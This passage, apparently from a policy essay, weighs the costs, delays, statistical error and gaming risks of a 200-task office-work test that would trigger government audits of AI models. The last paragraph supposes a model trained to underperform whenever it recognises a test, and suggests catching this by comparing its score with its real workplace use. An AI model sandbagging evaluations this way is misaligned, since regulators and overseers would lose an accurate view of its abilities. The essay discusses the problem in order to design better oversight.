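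The test would cost about $1 million under rough assumptions. Writing each task takes 20 hours, a professional's attempt takes another 20, and marking the professional's attempt and the model's three attempts takes four hours in total. For 200 tasks, that makes 8,800 hours, or $880,000 at $100 an hour. The model's 600 attempts, at $200 each, add $120,000.

Delay could cost far more. If the runs take one week, marking three and appeals two, the audits would start six weeks after submission. Audits triggered by a declaration could start the same day. The ministry could forbid the developer to release the model during those six weeks. If the launch would have earned $50 million a week, waiting would cost the developer up to $300 million. The real cost would probably be lower, since companies often use a model internally before they sell it.

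The new rule can also misclassify a model by chance. On a 200-task test, a model that would complete 46% of such tasks in the long run has about a one in eight chance of reaching 50%, and one that would complete 54% has about the same chance of falling short. A ministry that fears acting late more than acting early should lower the pass mark.

The ministry's new rule is also less ambitious than the original, because it measures only office work. A model could fail at invoices and contracts but still be excellent at hacking, so cyberattacks need a separate trigger with its own tests.

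### Will developers game any milestone that matters?

Once audits depend on 200 office tasks, developers will train their models for that kind of work. ARC Prize believes that models were trained heavily for both its first and second sets of puzzles. A sceptic could conclude that any measure loses its value once money depends on it.

The institute could replace its tasks every six months, much as exam boards write new tests every year. Two rounds a year, with one model tested in each, would cost about $2 million in total. Practice would also do less harm than it does with coloured grids. A developer that trains its model on thousands of invoices, contracts and budgets may raise its score, but it will also make the model better at the work the ministry cares about. The test becomes misleading only if the model learns something peculiar to the tasks, such as a marker's favourite layout. Drawing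 tasks at random from jobs that firms have recently paid for would make such quirks harder to learn.

New tasks make it hard to compare scores from one year to the next. If scores fall from 48% to 40%, the models may have got worse or the tasks may have got harder. The institute could use the same 40 secret tasks in both rounds, and if a model's score on those stays the same, the new tasks are probably harder. But these tasks might leak, especially if the model runs on the developer's computers, so the institute would have to replace them gradually.

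Renewing the test's tasks each year does much less to stop a developer from hiding what its model can do. A model trained to fail when it recognises a test could fail on this year's tasks as easily as on last year's. To catch that, the institute would need to compare the model's score with its performance in ordinary work. If a model fails 70% of the test's contracts but the developer's own legal department has used it for months with few corrections, the inspectors should ask why.
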